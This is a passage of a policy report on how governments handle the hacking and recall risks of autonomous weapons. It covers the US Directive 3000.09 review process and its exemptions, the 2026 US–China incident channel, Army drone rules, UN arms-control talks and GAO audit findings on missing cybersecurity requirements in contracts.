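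But if a state keeps its defences completely secret, a rival has to guess how well a weapon is protected, and players in the wargame tended to overrate their own cyber weapons. Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative routes, partly because an attacker who is unsure of success is more likely to hold back. A state could therefore gain by showing that its defences are strong without revealing how they work. The helicopter's attackers had its source code and still failed, which suggests that a good design can remain secure even after a fair amount about it is disclosed.

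During a tense peace, a state could tell its neighbour that its armed patrols stay 20 kilometres from the border and disarm after three hours. A munition found beyond that limit would look more like an accident or a hack, and the neighbour could safely shoot it down. In a war, the enemy could use the same announcement to decide where to place its radars.

Rivals could also agree not to interfere with each other's recall signals, since both lose if a munition cannot be stopped after a ceasefire. Such a promise would be hard to keep in battle, because a jammer that blocks attack orders may block recalls too. Schneider and colleagues add that, more generally, a state that restrains its own cyber operations has no real way to verify that its rival is doing the same. They still want governments to discuss the dangers of automation and delegation, on which their players shared no norms.

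### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. The White House uses the term "SI incidents", from the Trump administration's term "super intelligence", and the Chinese text uses "AI incidents". Neither quoted statement defines an incident or mentions weapons. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments also set up a regular dialogue, which was to meet by November.

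Progress since then is hard to judge. Before a second summit in Shenzhen that November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as a goal of the talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

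Even if put in writing, those words would barely restrict the radar-hunting munition, because a single flight is hardly a major operation and a person launches it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said there were too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or escalate a war.

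A working channel could still help in the hours after a wrongful strike, when the victim is deciding whether to retaliate. The owner could report the strike before the victim works out what happened, give the positions of other munitions in the air and help the victim shoot them down. A phone call alone proves little, since an owner that attacked on purpose could make the same call. The owner would be more believable if it also grounded every munition of that type, because a state planning further attacks would be reluctant to give them up.

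## What do governments require, and how much of it is carried out?

The United States has detailed public rules that require its armed forces to protect autonomous weapons in proportion to the harm an intruder could do, and to test them against cyberattack. But many weapons do not go through the most senior review, auditors have found programmes whose contracts left out security, and secrecy keeps the public from checking much of the rest. Other governments have mostly agreed on general principles, and talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

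### How the American directive treats hacking

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to choose safety features, anti-tamper measures, cybersecurity and operator controls appropriate to "the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or unauthorized parties interfering" with the weapon. By this standard, a munition that searches farmland for two hours needs stronger protection than a short-range missile fired at a warship.

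The rule is sensible because it makes engineers consider what an intruder could do with the weapon, as well as how likely a break-in is. But it doesn't specify how many weapons to count, although one software flaw can affect a whole fleet. A designer who considers one munition at a time could reasonably choose much weaker protection than one who considers the fleet.

The directive also requires repeated cyber testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever purchasing route a programme uses. Testers must assume an enemy who adapts and takes realistic countermeasures. They must also look for unplanned behaviour that can emerge when a weapon's parts work together.

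An autonomous weapon that goes out to find its own targets normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

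| Subject | What officials verify before development | What they verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The design addresses tampering and cyberattack | The protections are in place |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon under such conditions |
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders to exercise it | Training and controls have been shown to allow it |
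| Monitoring | No separate requirement | Someone is watching for changes that could cause failures |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

The first review comes early enough to change the design, which matters for features such as a firing gate that engineers can't easily add later, but reviewers can check only plans and drawings. At the second review they have test results, but by then the department has spent most of the development money, and refusing approval is much harder.

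Once the weapon is in use, the armed service that owns it must keep monitoring it and notice when a change in its design or surroundings calls for new tests, so that it can still "resist interference by unauthorized parties". This may be the hardest requirement to meet, because the most important change could be an enemy's discovery of a new way to hack the weapon, which the enemy will try to hide.

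### Which weapons skip the senior review

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

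The Phalanx gun would normally fall under the second exemption. The radar-hunting munition would need the review because it is an offensive weapon and nobody selects its individual targets. Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's requirements for cybersecurity and testing, but the three senior officials don't check whether they do.

Much therefore depends on who decides that a weapon is exempt. Pentagon purchasing rules must require programmes to document the decision. A working group of officials can advise on it, but only when an armed service or agency asks. A programme office that mistakenly believes its drone is semi-autonomous has no reason to ask. This is most worrying for drones that only a software setting keeps semi-autonomous, because the people who might question how well that setting is protected may never see the design.

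The directive does not cover some equipment, including mines, unarmed platforms and munitions that an operator guides by hand. It therefore excludes an unarmed drone that relays orders to armed ones, although an intruder in the relay might be able to reach the weapons. Other Pentagon cybersecurity rules still cover such a drone.

Finally, the directive doesn't define the "urgent military need" that justifies waiving the senior review, and it sets no expiry date for waivers. Officials are most likely to ask for waivers in a war, when an enemy is also most likely to use a flaw it has been saving. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a law passed for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. This gives officials a reason to use waivers sparingly, but it doesn't let Congress block one.

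Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the risks of these weapons, including security and accountability risks. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, reported that advocates and experts found it helpful, mainly because it added a flow chart and the working group without imposing major new limits. These views are compatible, because the directive covers relevant concerns about hacking but lets the Pentagon decide whether they have been adequately addressed.

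### The revision due in September 2026

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline, which passed on 3 September, and called for annual reviews after that. CSIS notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews could help security, since attackers' methods change faster than the policy has, with just over ten years between its first two versions. They could also make it easier to loosen a requirement gradually.

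Two passages in the memorandum matter for weapons that an enemy might hack. The first requires that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or to alter it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer's remote off switch would break this rule. Removing the switch would give anyone who had hacked the manufacturer one less way to reach the weapon, but the armed forces would need their own way to stop the weapon and install repairs.

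The second passage requires AI systems to be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. If the revised directive applied this definition strictly to each weapon in flight, a munition with no communications link would not meet it. Officials could also read the definition more loosely, so that monitoring the fleet between missions would be enough.

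By early December, another 90 days had passed since the deadline, and no revised directive appeared to be public. An unpublished one could still exist. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new doctrine, which was unclassified but unpublished, suggested that future wars might require "completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, so legislators would probably learn of a revision before the public did.

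Congress may also write its own rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate defence bill that would put the senior review into law. The bill would also require that human controllers be able to supervise the weapons, intervene in or stop an attack, and receive adequate monitoring data. Taken literally, these clauses would rule out an isolated munition, even on the open sea, where isolation may be safer. Legislators could avoid this by allowing exceptions for short flights and places without civilians.

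The bill's incident repository may be its most useful part for security. It would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses from all covered systems. Similar cases reported by several services might reveal a shared flaw or an attack that no single service would notice. The repository would also be valuable to an enemy who stole it, since it would list what goes wrong with American weapons.

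The House version of the bill was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon. Liang said it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would become law.

### What the Autonomous Warfare Command could change

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters for drones and robotic weapons across the armed forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

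The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command does not yet exist. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. If Congress does not pass the laws the command needs, the planners expect the defence secretary to delegate whatever authority he already has.

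The project will probably affect purchasing first. The National Law Review reports that the office in charge is to develop a new process that connects operators, developers and manufacturers and emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A separate task force handles operational testing, training and deployment. The Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests.

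With these jobs close together, operators who find a fault could reach the engineers within days. A single command could also require every drone to use the same checks on orders and updates, and compare failures across the services. But a command eager to field a weapon would also be judging whether it was ready. GAO's review of earlier weapons found that programme officials had dismissed test results as unrealistic, and a tester who works for the same commander as the programme officials will find such objections harder to resist.

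An independent test office could correct for this, but the Pentagon's test office lost much of its staff in 2025, and Liang reports that the latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. None of the published plans for the command exempts its weapons from Directive 3000.09 or the senior review, but a command judged on speed would have good reason to ask for more waivers or to argue that its weapons are exempt.

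A September 2026 Pentagon memo is meant to speed up approvals for weapons that shoot down or disable drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, tested systems should get permission to operate and connect to networks within days or weeks. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

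Counting delay as a risk is reasonable, since soldiers die when a defence against drones arrives late. The memo also bars a service from repeating another's safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates new risk. This saves time, but if the first reviewers miss a flaw, every service that relies on their review will miss it too. A short independent check of the most dangerous functions would take much less time than a full second review. The memo covers only counter-drone systems, so the radar-hunting munition would not benefit from it.

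### Do the Army's drone rules reward isolation?

On 5 February 2026, the US Army's chief information officer issued interim cybersecurity rules for drones that weigh up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms). ExecutiveGov reports that such a drone needs two approvals before it can connect to the department's network, one to operate and one to connect. A drone that works alone or in a closed loop, without connecting to Army networks, needs no formal authorisation if it meets other requirements. Models on an approved list are approved to operate as a type, but still need approval to connect.

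A colonel who wants drones next month therefore has a good reason to choose ones that stay off the network. The Army gains some security from this isolation, because an infected drone that never connects can't spread malware to headquarters, and an intruder at headquarters can't use the network to reach the drone. The rule also spares small units a slow process designed for much larger computer systems.

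But a standalone drone is isolated only from the Army's network. It usually still has a radio link to its own controller, which an enemy can jam or attack, and it runs software that came from a supplier. Someone may update it from a laptop that has been connected to the internet. The formal authorisation might have caught a default password or an unsigned update.

The exemption thus does more to protect the network from the drone than to protect people from a hacked drone. That is reasonable for an unarmed scouting quadcopter, but it would be a poor choice for an armed drone that selects its own targets if no other rule applied. Directive 3000.09 would still require cyber testing of such a weapon, as well as the senior review unless the weapon was exempt from that review. A 15-kilogram loitering munition would be under the weight limit, but the Army might treat it as a munition rather than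 a small drone.

A better rule could keep the exemption from network paperwork but add a short check of any drone that carries a warhead. An inspector could confirm that the drone rejects unsigned software and forged orders, and that its owner has replaced the factory passwords and keys. For most models, one inspection per software version would be enough.

### What countries have agreed internationally

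The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In 2019 its members adopted 11 guiding principles on these weapons. Under principle (f), states that develop or acquire them should consider physical security, safeguards such as "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", and the risks that terrorists will obtain the weapons and that the weapons will spread.

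It is useful that states with very different policies accepted hacking as a problem specific to these weapons. But the principles are not binding, and a government can comply with this one by considering cybersecurity and then deciding not to spend money on it. The principle also doesn't mention recall, so a state could protect a munition from hackers by removing the link that would let anyone stop it.

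The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to develop an international instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not immediately mandated negotiations on a binding instrument.

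About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The talks were held under a convention that works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. States could agree on a treaty faster in the General Assembly, but it would do little about the most capable weapons if the states that build them stayed out.

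The Red Cross wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. Such a ban could arguably cover a weapon so badly protected that its owner can't say who will control it. But states would disagree about which weapons the ban covered, and they would have trouble checking each other's software. A requirement to show that a weapon can still be recalled under jamming would be easier to test, though few armies would want to demonstrate this in front of rivals.

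NATO's approach is close to the American one. In 2021 it adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI. One calls for testing the safety, security and robustness of AI systems throughout their lives, and another for being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon's AI principles, which Directive 3000.09 reproduces, contain nearly the same wording. NATO's principles include no equivalent of the American senior review, so each member decides how to apply them.

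In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It described these as weapons that are lethal, work without any human control during their whole mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. China would allow other autonomous weapons, provided people can suspend them at any time.

Unlike the American directive, this proposal makes the ability to stop a weapon central. But if a weapon must have all five features to be banned, adding a recall radio to the radar-hunting munition would make it acceptable, even though an enemy could jam the radio. The proposal would be much stronger if it covered weapons that an enemy can make impossible to stop.

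### What auditors have found

GAO's 2021 report provides the clearest public evidence on compliance. Three of the five programmes it examined had awarded contracts without cybersecurity requirements. A contractor only has to build what the contract specifies, so if the armed forces ask for security later, they usually have to pay for a change, and the design may no longer allow it.

GAO wanted contracts to define the requirement, the conditions for accepting or rejecting the work, and how the government would verify it. For the radar-hunting munition, a contract that asks for "appropriate cybersecurity" would be almost useless in a dispute. A better one might require the munition to reject every order with an invalid authentication tag, have government testers send it 10,000 forged orders, and let the government refuse delivery if the munition accepted any of them.

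At the time, only the Air Force had service-wide guidance on how to write such requirements into contracts. GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps produce their own. Five programmes are too few to show how common the problem was across the Pentagon, and the report wasn't specifically about autonomous weapons. It is also five years old, so newer contracts may be better.

Later test results give reason to doubt that the problem has gone away. In fiscal year 2023, five years after GAO's first warning, the test office found that simple radio attacks caused critical mission disruptions. The directive requires that office to judge whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have been tested realistically against an enemy. The cuts to the office make independent checks of newer programmes' cyber test results less likely. With fewer staff, it may have to rely more on the programmes'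 own reports.

### What outsiders can't check

Nobody outside the government can say how often the Pentagon follows its own review process. In 2023, officials repeatedly declined to tell reporters which weapons had gone through the review or would do so, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed lethal autonomous weapons. If the review has never rejected a weapon, the public can't tell whether that is because programmes prepare well or because officials approve everything.

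Official statements can mislead readers about what the rules require. In June 2026, a Pentagon official told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This suggests that a person approves each attack, which the directive doesn't require. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise by choosing the area and type of target before launch.

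Congress can see more, because until the end of 2029 the Pentagon must send the congressional defence committees a yearly report on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Committee members can ask how many weapons received waivers and whether testers attacked the weapons' radio links. But they depend on the Pentagon for the answers, and few have staff who could judge a cyber test.

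Some of this secrecy is necessary, because an enemy could use a list of failed tests to decide where to attack. But the Pentagon could publish much more than it does. An enemy would learn almost nothing useful from the number of weapons reviewed, rejected and exempted each year, or the number that entered service before independent testers had tried to hack them.
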